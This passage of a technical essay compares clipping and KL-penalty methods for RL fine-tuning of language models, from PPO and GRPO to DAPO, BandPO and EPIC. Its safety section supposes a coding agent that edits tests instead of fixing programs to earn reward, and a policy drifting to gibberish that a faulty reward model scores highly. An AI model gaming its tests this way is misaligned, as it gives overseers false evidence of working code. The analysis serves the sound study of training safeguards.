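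*OR ELSE* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further beyond the boundary but does not bound the step. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect, however large the step. At later steps, a token beyond the boundary contributes no gradient, so the clipped objective does not pull it back towards the interval. Its probability can still change, because all tokens share the model's parameters and the optimiser carries momentum over from earlier steps.

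In their PPO runs with ε = 0.2, the absolute logarithm of the update ratio averaged about 0.3 to 0.5 near the end of training. The clipping boundaries are at −0.22 and +0.18 on the same log scale, so the average movement was larger than the distance to either boundary.

### Small steps that add up

The old policy changes with every batch, so movements that clipping permits can accumulate. In the three-response example, suppose that each response is a single token and that training raises the probability of the gibberish C by a factor of 1.2 per batch, while the probabilities of A and B shrink in proportion.

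| Batch | Probability of C | KL from the old policy | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.1% | 0.0002 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 24 | 8.0% | 0.001 nats | 0.27 nats |
| 35 | 59% | 0.02 nats | 3.4 nats |
| 37 | 85% | 0.06 nats | 5.5 nats |

C's update ratio never leaves the interval, yet its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.85 in 37 batches. The ratios of A and B also stay inside through batch 35. In the last two batches they fall to 0.71 and 0.51, but clipping can only remove the gradients from A and B, so updates on C can still lower their probabilities. The KL divergences of the 37 separate updates add up to 0.17 nats, so logging the KL divergence of each update would give almost no warning.

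The example assumes that C appears in every batch and always has a positive advantage. A response with probability 0.001 would be missing from many batches at first, which would slow its rise. But C could also rise faster, because clipping does not enforce the factor of 1.2. For comparison, the style runs of Ziegler and colleagues had about 1,950 batches.

A reference penalty changes where this process ends. At β = 1, the optimal probability of C is 1.0%, which training reaches at about batch 13. At β = 0.5, it is 7.7%, which training reaches at about batch 24. Above these probabilities, the penalty on C outweighs its lead in reward. Clipping sets no such limit on C's probability, so it cannot replace the reference penalty.

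PPO and GRPO clip each token separately, so the probability of a long response can change greatly within a single batch. If every token in a 37-token response becomes 1.2 times as probable, the whole response becomes about 850 times as probable.

### Penalising movement from the old policy

A KL penalty towards the old policy does the same job as clipping in a different form. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two versions of PPO. The penalised version maximises the average of w · A minus

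β · KL(π_old ‖ π_θ)

This β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the old policy, and is separate from the coefficient of the reference penalty. It is hard to set because training can become unstable if it is too low, and the policy explores too little if it is too high. Su and colleagues consider clipping easier to tune, but note that it applies only to the tokens that the old policy sampled.

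They illustrate this gap with four possible tokens. The old policy gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0, and after several updates the current policy gives them 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If the batch contains only the first token, its ratio is 0.96 and clipping does nothing. But the third token's probability has fallen by about half, and the two tokens that had zero probability under the old policy now have 11% between them. The KL from the old policy to the current one is 0.145 nats. If every ratio had stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL could have been at most about 0.02 nats.

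Their remedy adds a second test to clipping. It drops a token's gradient if the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position has changed by more than 5%. In the example, entropy rises by 58%, from 0.422 to 0.666 nats. They added the test to DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping bound, and trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 45.9% to 48.4%, while on AIME 2024 it hardly changed (62.0% and 62.1%). Entropy was also steadier during training. The test covers the whole distribution, but like clipping, it only removes gradients and compares the policy with its previous snapshot.

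A penalty towards the old policy also lets drift accumulate. It is an extreme case of the moving references discussed earlier, because the reference changes at every batch. With the reverse KL and exact optimisation, C overtakes A at the 32nd batch even at β = 10.

### How often clipping acts

Clipping may have little effect in ordinary RLHF. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. In their PPO runs, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average for every combination of model and dataset. When they turned clipping off for both the policy and the value model, the reward curves hardly changed and, if anything, improved slightly.

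They attribute this to the model's starting point. PPO was designed for agents that often begin by acting randomly, whereas a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. Its updates are smaller and less erratic, so there is less for clipping to prevent.

Even when they removed clipping, Ahmadian and colleagues kept the KL penalty towards the reference policy, which they described as crucial because the text loses coherence without it. Their test of clipping compared only reward. They also report perplexity, but for complete methods that differ in more than clipping. PPO scored 40.4 and a simpler policy gradient without clipping scored 39.0. PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens and the other method's averaged 39.1, so the small difference in perplexity is weak evidence of how clipping affects fluency.

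More recent training often makes heavier use of each batch. To study this, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained 80 Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, varying the number of passes over each batch and, in some runs, the number of mini-batches it was split into. With one pass and no mini-batches, the update ratio is always 1 when the code computes the gradient, so clipping never acts.

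As the number of passes grew, GRPO clipped a larger share of tokens. Training became unstable at around eight passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. Splitting a fresh batch into as many as eight mini-batches did not cause a collapse by itself, but it could when combined with four passes, which were otherwise safe. The low clipping rate that Ahmadian and colleagues found therefore applies to training on nearly fresh text, not to heavy reuse. A rising rate is also a warning sign, since the unstable runs clipped more tokens and still collapsed.

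Where the boundary sits can also affect results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, raised GRPO's upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this roughly halved the clipping rate and raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 17.6% to 20.5%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell slightly, from 49.0% to 48.4%. These runs used four mini-batches per batch and verifiable rewards, so they do not repeat the earlier test with a reward model, but they do show that the clipping bound is worth tuning in this kind of training.

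### Replacing the flat part of the objective

Beyond the boundary, PPO's objective is flat and the gradient stops abruptly. Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO), the method of Çağatan and colleagues, replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty. For each token it maximises

w · A − (|A| / 2ε) · (w − 1)²

For a positive advantage, this expression is highest at w = 1 + ε and falls on either side. A token with w above 1 + ε therefore receives a gradient that pushes w back down towards that value.

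Output Reset, the method of Rane and colleagues, makes the gradient fade out instead. It minimises

[ max(0, m − sign(A) · log w) ]²

where m is a margin, set to 0.2 in their experiments. The loss reaches zero smoothly when the token has moved by m in the favoured direction, and stays at zero after that. Only the sign of the advantage counts, so a slightly good token and an excellent one have the same target.

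The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the log-probability of a token with an advantage of 1, with both margins at 0.2. Output Reset's loss is on a different scale, so its values can only be compared with each other.

| Update ratio | Clipping | CFPO | Output Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 0 | −1.40 | 0 |

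Of the three, only CFPO pulls a token's probability back after it has overshot. But it pulls towards a ratio of 1.2 to the old policy, the same step as in the example where C rises to 85%. Neither new objective includes the reference policy, so both still need a separate penalty to limit total drift.

Çağatan and colleagues tested CFPO in RLHF with Llama-3-8B. They used OpenRLHF's supervised model, reward model and settings, and changed only the clipped objective. They also ran both versions without the reference penalty. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4.1), scores on IFEval (which tests whether a model follows exact instructions), and average accuracy on six tests of general ability.

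| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-corrected win rate | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clipping, with reference penalty | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| Clipping, no reference penalty | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO, with reference penalty | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no reference penalty | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

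With clipping, responses grew longer as the reward rose, and correcting for length removed much of the gain in win rate. CFPO kept length stable, and its length-corrected win rate was about 3 to 4 points higher. It also lost less general ability, with its average falling about 4–5% below the supervised model's, compared with 12–16% for clipping.

In this experiment, the choice of update limit affected general ability more than the reference penalty did. Removing the penalty lowered the clipped model's average score by 2.6 points, almost entirely because its accuracy on the arithmetic test GSM8K fell from 81.3% to 68.3%. CFPO's average fell by only 0.5 points. However, the researchers used one default coefficient and did not try stronger penalties.

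CFPO's reward also rose more slowly, so its policies may have kept more of their abilities by moving less from the reference. Plotting reward against KL from the reference could test this, but Çağatan and colleagues plot the KL between consecutive policies instead. They also did not have people rate fluency. In the mathematics runs that started from base models without supervised fine-tuning, models trained with CFPO more often gave incomplete answers or answered in an unintended language, which suggests that fluency should be checked directly.

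In those mathematics runs, CFPO generally matched GRPO's accuracy, though it did worse on GSM8K with two of the three base models. It also remained stable with more passes over each batch, but at 16 passes, training broke down under CFPO as well for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base models.

The evidence for Output Reset comes from a much smaller experiment, in which Rane and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, with four gradient steps per batch and three random seeds per method. The last column gives the average absolute logarithm of the update ratio near the end of training.

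| Method | Final reward-model score | Movement from the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with clipping | 0.195 ± 0.110 | 0.3–0.5 |
| PPO with Output Reset | 0.500 ± 0.158 | 0.3–0.5 |
| GRPO with clipping | 0.488 ± 0.080 | 5–13 |
| GRPO with Output Reset | 0.457 ± 0.027 | 5–13 |

Output Reset raised the score under PPO but not under GRPO, and it did not consistently reduce how far the policy moved under either. The GRPO figures are large, since a log-ratio of 5 means that a token's probability changed by a factor of about 150 while the model trained on a single batch. Output Reset's loss was close to zero at the same time, so a small loss does not show that the policy has stayed close.

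Rane and colleagues did not isolate the cause of this drift. They list several candidates, including the groups of only two responses, the shorter length limit and the placement of the reference penalty. The placement is a strong candidate because the PPO runs put the reference log-ratio in the reward, while the GRPO runs added it directly to the loss. Adding it to the loss gives the k1 loss from the previous section, which becomes harmful after the first gradient step on a batch.

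The reward model produced the scores during training, and it ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly. Rane and colleagues did not measure fluency or distance from the reference policy, and they propose logging that distance in future work.

### Changing the width of the interval

Two other methods keep clipping but change where it begins. One of them, BandPO, addresses how clipping treats rare tokens. With an upper bound of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 can gain only 0.016 per batch before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.8 can gain 0.16. The probability of useful but unusual choices therefore grows slowly.

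BandPO instead sets one limit δ on the divergence between the old and current next-token distributions, and works out which ratios this allows for each token. The largest possible change in one token's probability p comes from rescaling all the others by the same factor. For an f-divergence with function f, the bounds on the ratio w are the two solutions of

p · f(w) + (1 − p) · f( (1 − w·p) / (1 − p) ) = δ

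or the end of the possible range where no solution exists. For χ², with f(w) = (w − 1)², this gives 1 ± √(δ(1 − p)/p), so the interval widens as the token becomes rarer. With KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 2.4 for a token at 0.08 and 1.13 for one at 0.8.

Li and colleagues trained four models on mathematics with BandPO and with GRPO. The scores are average accuracy on the three competitions.

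| Model size | GRPO | GRPO, upper bound 1.28 | BandPO, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| 3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| 7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| 8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

In the 3-billion-parameter run, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, but it almost never stopped a token with a probability below 0.2 from becoming more likely. Blocked increases of this kind made up about a fifth of all clipping under the fixed bounds, and up to 60% early in the GRPO run. Entropy settled near 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with GRPO, so the BandPO policy kept more variety in its next-token choices. BandPO's accuracy was about 20.4% with δ at 0.03 and 20.3% with δ at 0.10.

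The extra room for rare tokens helps when the reward is reliable, but it also speeds up exploits. With the KL bound above, C could rise from 0.1% to 5.4% in the first batch and reach 86% after seven. With a bound of 1.2, this would take 37 batches. A checker that rejects gibberish would never reward C, but a faulty reward model might. The main experiments all use verifiable rewards and report accuracy, entropy and clipping rates. They do not test fluency or distance from the reference policy. BandPO's full objective still includes a separate reference penalty.

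The other method, EPIC, deals with small changes that add up within a response. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that, among recent large models, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip individual tokens, whereas Ling-2.6 uses GSPO, which clips on one ratio for the whole response. Token clipping can miss a steady drift along the response, while a response-level ratio can discard useful early tokens because of later ones.

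EPIC uses the prefix ratio, which is the product of the update ratios from the first token up to the present one. This is the exact weight needed to correct for both the probability of reaching that point in the text and the probability of the token chosen there. To set the bounds, EPIC uses the expression

φ(w) = w − 1 − log w

which has the same form as the k3 estimator. Averaged over prefixes from the old policy, it gives the KL from the old to the current distribution over prefixes. At position t, the method allows φ to reach t · δ divided by the geometric mean of the old token probabilities so far. It has separate values of δ for rises and falls, and takes the t-th root of the ratio and its bounds to keep long responses on the same scale as short ones.

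Suppose C is 100 tokens long. With the published settings, δ = 0.002 for rises and 0.0005 for falls, the ratio for the complete response can lie between about 0.71 and 1.80 before clipping begins. Clipping each token's ratio at 1.2 puts no practical limit on the ratio for the whole response, since 100 factors of 1.2 multiply to about 80 million. EPIC is therefore much stricter within a batch. But its limit starts again with each batch, so C's probability could still pass 50% within 11 batches.

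The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems with eight updates per batch and averaged three runs. Average accuracy on four competitions was 39.3% for EPIC, 35.5% for DAPO, 32.8% for GSPO and 28.7% for GRPO. The scores may be somewhat high for every method because Li and colleagues selected each run's best checkpoint on the same four competitions. EPIC clipped about 20–23% of positions, but it clips based on prefix ratios, so this figure is not comparable with the 5% for token ratios in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. The main comparisons cover accuracy, training reward and clipping, but not fluency or distance from the reference policy.

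## Training with clipping and no reference penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models set β to zero, which leaves clipping as the only explicit limit on how far the policy moves. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. These recipes omit it mainly because their reward comes from a program that compares an answer with a known solution. The program's scores aren't limited to such a range, although it can still have loopholes.

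Long responses also make the penalty large. Suppose training changes a model's reasoning by an average of 0.01 nats per token. Over a 10,000-token response this adds up to 100 nats, which is a penalty of 5 points at β = 0.05. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, training can gain at most 2 points, so the penalty would outweigh the gain even if the change made every answer correct. A much smaller change could be enough in principle. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, restricting it to its correct responses takes only 6.9 nats. But training for long reasoning also makes responses longer and changes how they proceed, which moves the policy further from its starting point.

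Finally, the reference uses memory and computation. PPO with a reward model needs four networks: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference. GRPO with a verifiable reward needs only the policy and the reference, so dropping the penalty leaves only the policy. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, this frees 64 GB and saves a pass over every generated token.

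### DAPO

Many later projects copied the recipe in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* trains Qwen2.5-32B, a base model without supervised fine-tuning, on about 17,000 math problems with whole-number answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise.

The paper briefly argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning can diverge significantly from the initial model, whereas RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far. This is a good reason to expect the penalty to interfere with learning, but it does not show that the drift is harmless.

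Each batch contains 512 prompts with 16 responses each, and the algorithm takes 16 gradient steps on it. The clipping interval runs from 0.8 to 1.28 instead of the usual 0.8 to 1.2, which gives the probabilities of rare tokens more room to grow. Over ten batches, a token with a probability of 1% could reach about 6% with the usual upper bound and 12% with the higher one. The researchers raised the upper bound because entropy fell quickly in their first runs and some prompts produced nearly identical responses. Entropy stayed higher after the change. They kept the lower bound at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

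The researchers also noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition. Standard GRPO averages the loss within each response first, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response, and training does little to correct bad patterns in long text. DAPO gives every token in the batch equal weight. It also reduces the reward for long responses by an amount that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480.

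The researchers added the changes one at a time and measured accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + upper clipping bound of 1.28 | 38% |
| + gradual length charge | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + skip prompts with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

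DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many training steps. The table has no row for removing the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how the penalty would have affected the score.

### Current practice

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on extremely long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which trains a model to understand short video dramas, still uses DAPO's objective a year and a half after DAPO's release. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes have no reference policy.

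Open-instruct and some published experiments still use small reference penalties. Developers of closed models publish few training details, so it is hard to tell how common these penalties are in their models. The evidence for a general move away from the penalty comes mostly from open models and from tasks with checkable answers.

Lambert adds that regularisation is returning as models learn to use tools. Limits on drift from the policy that generated the text are returning, but the recipes he describes have not brought back the reference penalty. Training an agent creates new ways for the generating policy and the current one to differ. A task may take more than 20 turns, and the model can change before the task ends. The generation and training software can also compute slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters. In the TMax recipe for terminal agents, instability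 increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five.

One response is Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which uses an estimated divergence between the two policies, instead of the update ratio, to decide whether to drop a token's gradient. It measures this divergence by binary total variation, the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.3% has a ratio of 3, far outside the usual interval, but a total variation of only 0.002. One that goes from 90% to 75% has a ratio of 0.83, inside the interval, but a total variation of 0.15. GLM-5 and Kimi use other rules for dropping gradients for the same purpose.

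None of these rules limits total drift from the starting model. A small reference penalty can also steady training, as Shah and colleagues found with asynchronous generation, but in TMax it steadied training and lowered reward. For an agent with a reliable checker, a limit aimed at the mismatch itself seems better to try first.

### Removing the penalty with a learned reward

The main argument for β = 0 does not apply when a neural network supplies the reward. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy trained without a reference penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. Few studies test this directly, and most of those measure something other than fluency.

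Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 models to reason about a sentence and then translate it between English and Chinese. Part of the reward checked the format. In one version, the rest came from COMETKiwi, a network that predicts human ratings of translations. Using the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared a KL penalty (β = 0.01) with no penalty (β = 0) in three runs each. The penalty kept responses shorter, but translation scores improved about as much without it. Much of the improvement came before the unpenalised responses grew long. COMETKiwi supplied both these scores and part of the reward, so the comparison could not detect over-optimisation of the reward.

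The main models, all trained without a penalty, were also scored on BLEU, which counts word overlap with a human translation, and XCOMET, a separate learned metric that no version used as a reward. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter results.

| Reward | BLEU, to Chinese | XCOMET, to Chinese | BLEU, to English | XCOMET, to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 69.8 | 18.2 | 85.0 |
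| BLEU | 40.1 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 82.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 86.1 |
| Both | 41.0 | 76.4 | 24.0 | 86.2 |

Training on COMETKiwi improved the independent metric in both directions, so the gains were probably real, although word overlap fell. Training on BLEU lowered XCOMET by almost 3 points for translation into English. Training on the sum of the two rewards avoided both declines. The choice of reward had a large effect on quality in these runs, which used no reference penalty. The table includes no penalised runs, so it cannot show whether a penalty would have prevented the declines.

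In an older experiment with a standard RLHF reward model, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used PPO to train LLaMA 7B to follow instructions (*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*). They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a trainable correction to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the correction is the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, so it has about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. In total, they trained 0.2% of the model's parameters.

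Sun and colleagues used language models as judges to compare the results with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. They also had the tested models write biographies and measured the share of accurate claims. The first two rows are public models that other researchers had trained without LoRA.

| Training | Win rate | Accurate claims | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 37.0% | 39.7% | 121 |
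| Full PPO, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 248 |
| LoRA PPO, KL penalty | 46.7–47.5% | 39.4% | 171 |
| LoRA PPO, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% | 38.2% | 199 |
| LoRA PPO, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 218 |

In the third row, the lower win rate is for the ordinary log-ratio penalty and the higher one is for a version that counts negative log-ratios as zero. Removing the penalty thus raised the win rate slightly, but it also made biographies 27% longer, and judges tend to favour longer text. A typical biography contained 34 claims, about 21 of them wrong, compared with 27 claims, about 16 of them wrong, when the penalty was used.

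Without a penalty, the KL eventually grew to about six times its value under the ordinary penalty. Win rates were highest when the KL was between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token and fell beyond that, so the run without a penalty still had to be stopped before the KL grew too large. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA limited how far the policy moved by leaving most weights unchanged. They lacked the resources to test this by training the whole model without a penalty.

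The more recent comparison by Çağatan and colleagues, described earlier, is less favourable to dropping the penalty, since doing so in ordinary clipped training lowered arithmetic accuracy by 13 points. None of these three studies had people rate fluency with and without the penalty. The movie-review experiment by Ramamurthy and colleagues did, and coherence fell when the penalty was removed. With a learned reward, the evidence therefore favours keeping a penalty or a strict stopping rule until an independent test of the actual model shows that neither is needed.

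### Whether training on its own text keeps a policy close

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning may keep a model closer to its starting point than other training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some using GRPO without a penalty and others using supervised fine-tuning. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their earlier ability on six general benchmarks.

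The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. To study this, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to classify clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They trained it further on digits and tested it on clothing. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and at a given KL, the training method made no difference. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

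They attribute the smaller movement to the source of the training text. A simple algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers moved the model about as little as GRPO did. A method that learned from fixed examples moved it as much as supervised fine-tuning did, even though the method also used wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text it might never have written, whereas reinforcement learning reweights text it already produces.

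A theorem supports this account when rewards are 0 or 1. Of all the policies that always succeed, the starting model restricted to correct answers is the closest to the starting model in reverse KL. It is also the policy favoured when β is tiny. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-successful policy that the model can represent.

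The theorem applies when many policies tie for the highest reward, which is common with a checker and rare with a reward model. In the three-response example, there is only one optimal policy without a penalty, and it always produces the gibberish C, so favoring the nearest optimal policy gives no protection.

The proof also treats training as a series of complete reweightings, unlike ordinary gradient steps. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10%, and wrong answers 60%. The nearest successful policy gives the two correct answers 75% and 25% of the time, at a KL of 0.92 nats. But if each response has its own logit, a gradient step changes that logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the first correct answer and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the second. The more common answer becomes more likely relative to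 the other, although both earn the same reward, and repeated steps reduce variety. This may contribute to the entropy collapse that DAPO reports.

A policy can also lose variety while its KL stays small, like the earlier one that almost always gives answer A. A small KL does not guarantee that the text stays in the expected language either. When Feng and colleagues trained models to translate, models that began by reasoning in English gradually switched to the target language, although they were not rewarded for switching. This may be harmless for translation, but it makes the reasoning harder to check for anyone who does not read that language.

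### Evidence on forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested in *Retaining by Doing* whether the penalty explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or a number puzzle, then tested them on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety datasets. GRPO gave a similar balance of gains and losses with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

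The difference between GRPO and supervised training was much larger. Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 28 to 39 points on the other tasks after supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, but at most 3.4 points after GRPO. The model also forgot little after supervised training on text it generated itself at the start of each pass over the data. Chen and colleagues therefore agree that training on the model's own text is the main protection against forgetting, but they found that KL from the starting model did not always predict forgetting.

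Forgetting becomes more serious when a model learns several unfamiliar tasks in a row. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on each task just after learning it and again after all five.

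| Method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The penalty reduced the loss for this model from 10.9 points to 6.5. Across three model sizes, however, Luo and colleagues found that it consistently slowed learning of new tasks and did not consistently improve the final result. The unpenalised GRPO model also lost general ability, with its average on 11 other benchmarks falling from 59.5% to 53.1%, though supervised fine-tuning did worse at 44.9%.

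Their explanation is that the usual penalty measures drift on the wrong prompts. A model can stay close to its earlier behaviour on the chart questions it is learning and still change how it answers medical ones. They prove that the drop in average reward on an earlier task is at most

B · √(KL / 2)

where B is the range of the reward and KL is the forward KL per response, measured on the earlier task's prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL of 0.02 nats guarantees a drop of no more than 10 points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing.

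Their own method, Continual Policy Optimization, finds the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them, so it does not need the old prompts. Developers who still have those prompts could replay them and compute the KL on them, which would be more direct.

These studies are consistent if KL measured on the new task predicts forgetting only when the new prompts resemble the old ones, which is also how Luo and colleagues explain the difference. Leaving out the penalty often does little harm when training on a single task from a well-tuned starting model, but it is risky over a long sequence of tasks, where restoring the standard penalty may not help much.

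### Closeness to a trusted model as a safety measure

Another argument for the reference penalty is safety. Developers have usually tested the starting model and know roughly how it behaves. If training keeps the new model's outputs close to the starting model's, the new model should behave similarly even in situations nobody has tested, and it is less likely to find a strange way of earning reward. With β = 0, the objective has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

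How much safety a policy gains from staying close to its reference depends on the KL between them, measured here in nats. If the reference takes some harmful action in one response in a million, a policy at a KL of 1 nat could take it in about 9.5% of responses, and a policy at 13.8 nats could take it every time. In a 10,000-token response, 13.8 nats is an average of only 0.0014 nats per token. Keeping the harmful action below one response in 1,000 would require a KL limit of about 0.006 nats, but raising accuracy on a question from 60% to 90% takes at least 0.23 nats. A limit tight enough to exclude rare harmful actions would therefore also exclude most useful training.

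A penalty is even weaker against misbehaviour that the reference already shows occasionally. Suppose a coding agent solves half its tasks honestly, and its reference policy edits the tests instead of fixing the program in 1% of attempts. If editing the tests always earns the full reward of 1, switching to it entirely gains about 0.5 points. The KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.23 points. The agent's messages and code could remain fluent. The penalty depends on the probability of the text and doesn't account for its effects, which matter for safety and can be large even when the text is only a few ordinary tokens.

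Training can only reinforce actions that the policy samples. An action with a probability of one in a billion will hardly ever appear in training, with or without a penalty, so a sudden jump to a very different strategy is unlikely. Actions that appear occasionally are a greater concern because repeated small updates can make them common, as in the earlier clipping example.

One could also reply that the penalty still keeps text readable, which helps people review a model's reasoning. This benefit is more modest than preventing harmful plans, but there is stronger evidence for it. However, a model's actions are not necessarily safe just because its reasoning is readable.

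The forgetting studies are somewhat reassuring, because Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in an average that barely fell in most of their unpenalised runs. But an average can hide a decline on one task, and the datasets test responses to harmful requests, not the behaviour of agents with tools. Developers who rely on closeness to a trusted model should therefore measure that closeness on prompts where harm could occur, as well as on the training prompts, and test the model's actions separately.

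## Building the reference policy into the ratio

Some methods account for distance from the reference policy without a penalty, by putting the reference's probabilities into the ratio or weight that scales each update. These methods differ in whether they can bring a policy back toward the reference after it has drifted.

### PPO's clip with a frozen denominator

The simplest version keeps PPO's clipped objective but puts the reference policy in the denominator in place of the old policy:

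min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with ρ = π_θ/π_ref

Because this ratio is never reset, ε applies to all movement since the start of training. In the three-response example, with each response treated as a single token and ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise the probability of the gibberish C ends at 0.12%, and the incentive to raise that of the good answer A ends at 72%. If training stops there, the KL from the reference is 0.03 nats and the independent judge's score is 0.718, up from 0.598. A KL penalty that allows the same KL gives a score of about 0.709, because it lets C reach 0.34%.

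The clip therefore caps rare responses well, but it limits rare improvements as tightly as rare exploits. Suppose the reference gives the right next step in a proof a probability of 1%. The incentive to raise that probability ends at 1.2%, however long training continues. Ordinary PPO could raise it to 90% in 25 batches, at a factor of 1.2 per batch. An upper bound of 90 on the ratio would allow this, but it would also let C rise to 9%. Like PPO's own clip, the bound applies to each token separately, so it hardly limits the probability of a long response.

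The clip also doesn't pull the policy back toward the reference. Suppose the policy already produces C 10% of the time, perhaps because updates on other text raised its probability. C's reference ratio is 100 and its advantage is positive, so the clip makes its gradient zero. A KL penalty would subtract 4.6β from C's reward and could lower its probability. If C's advantage later turned negative, PPO's unclipped term would apply, and a single sample of C would count 100 times as much as usual.

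PPO's ratio also corrects for sampling the text from the old policy. Dividing by the reference probability instead gives the right correction only if the text came from the reference policy. Otherwise, it gives too much weight to responses that have become more common since training began and too little to those that have become rarer.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a limited version in *ARMOR* where this problem does not arise. One response in each group of 16 came from the reference policy, and they divided by the reference probability only for that response. Training was stable but reached lower accuracy than with their own ratio, explained later in this section. The other 15 responses used the ordinary update ratio, so the result is weak evidence about clipping every token against the reference.

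### DPO's reference log-ratio

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on fixed pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Its ratio to the reference policy follows from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, where the reward equals β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of a rejected response y_l from that of a preferred response y_w. Putting the difference into the formula for two-way choices gives the probability that a person prefers y_w. DPO replaces π* with the policy in training and minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

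loss = −log σ( β · [ log π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] )

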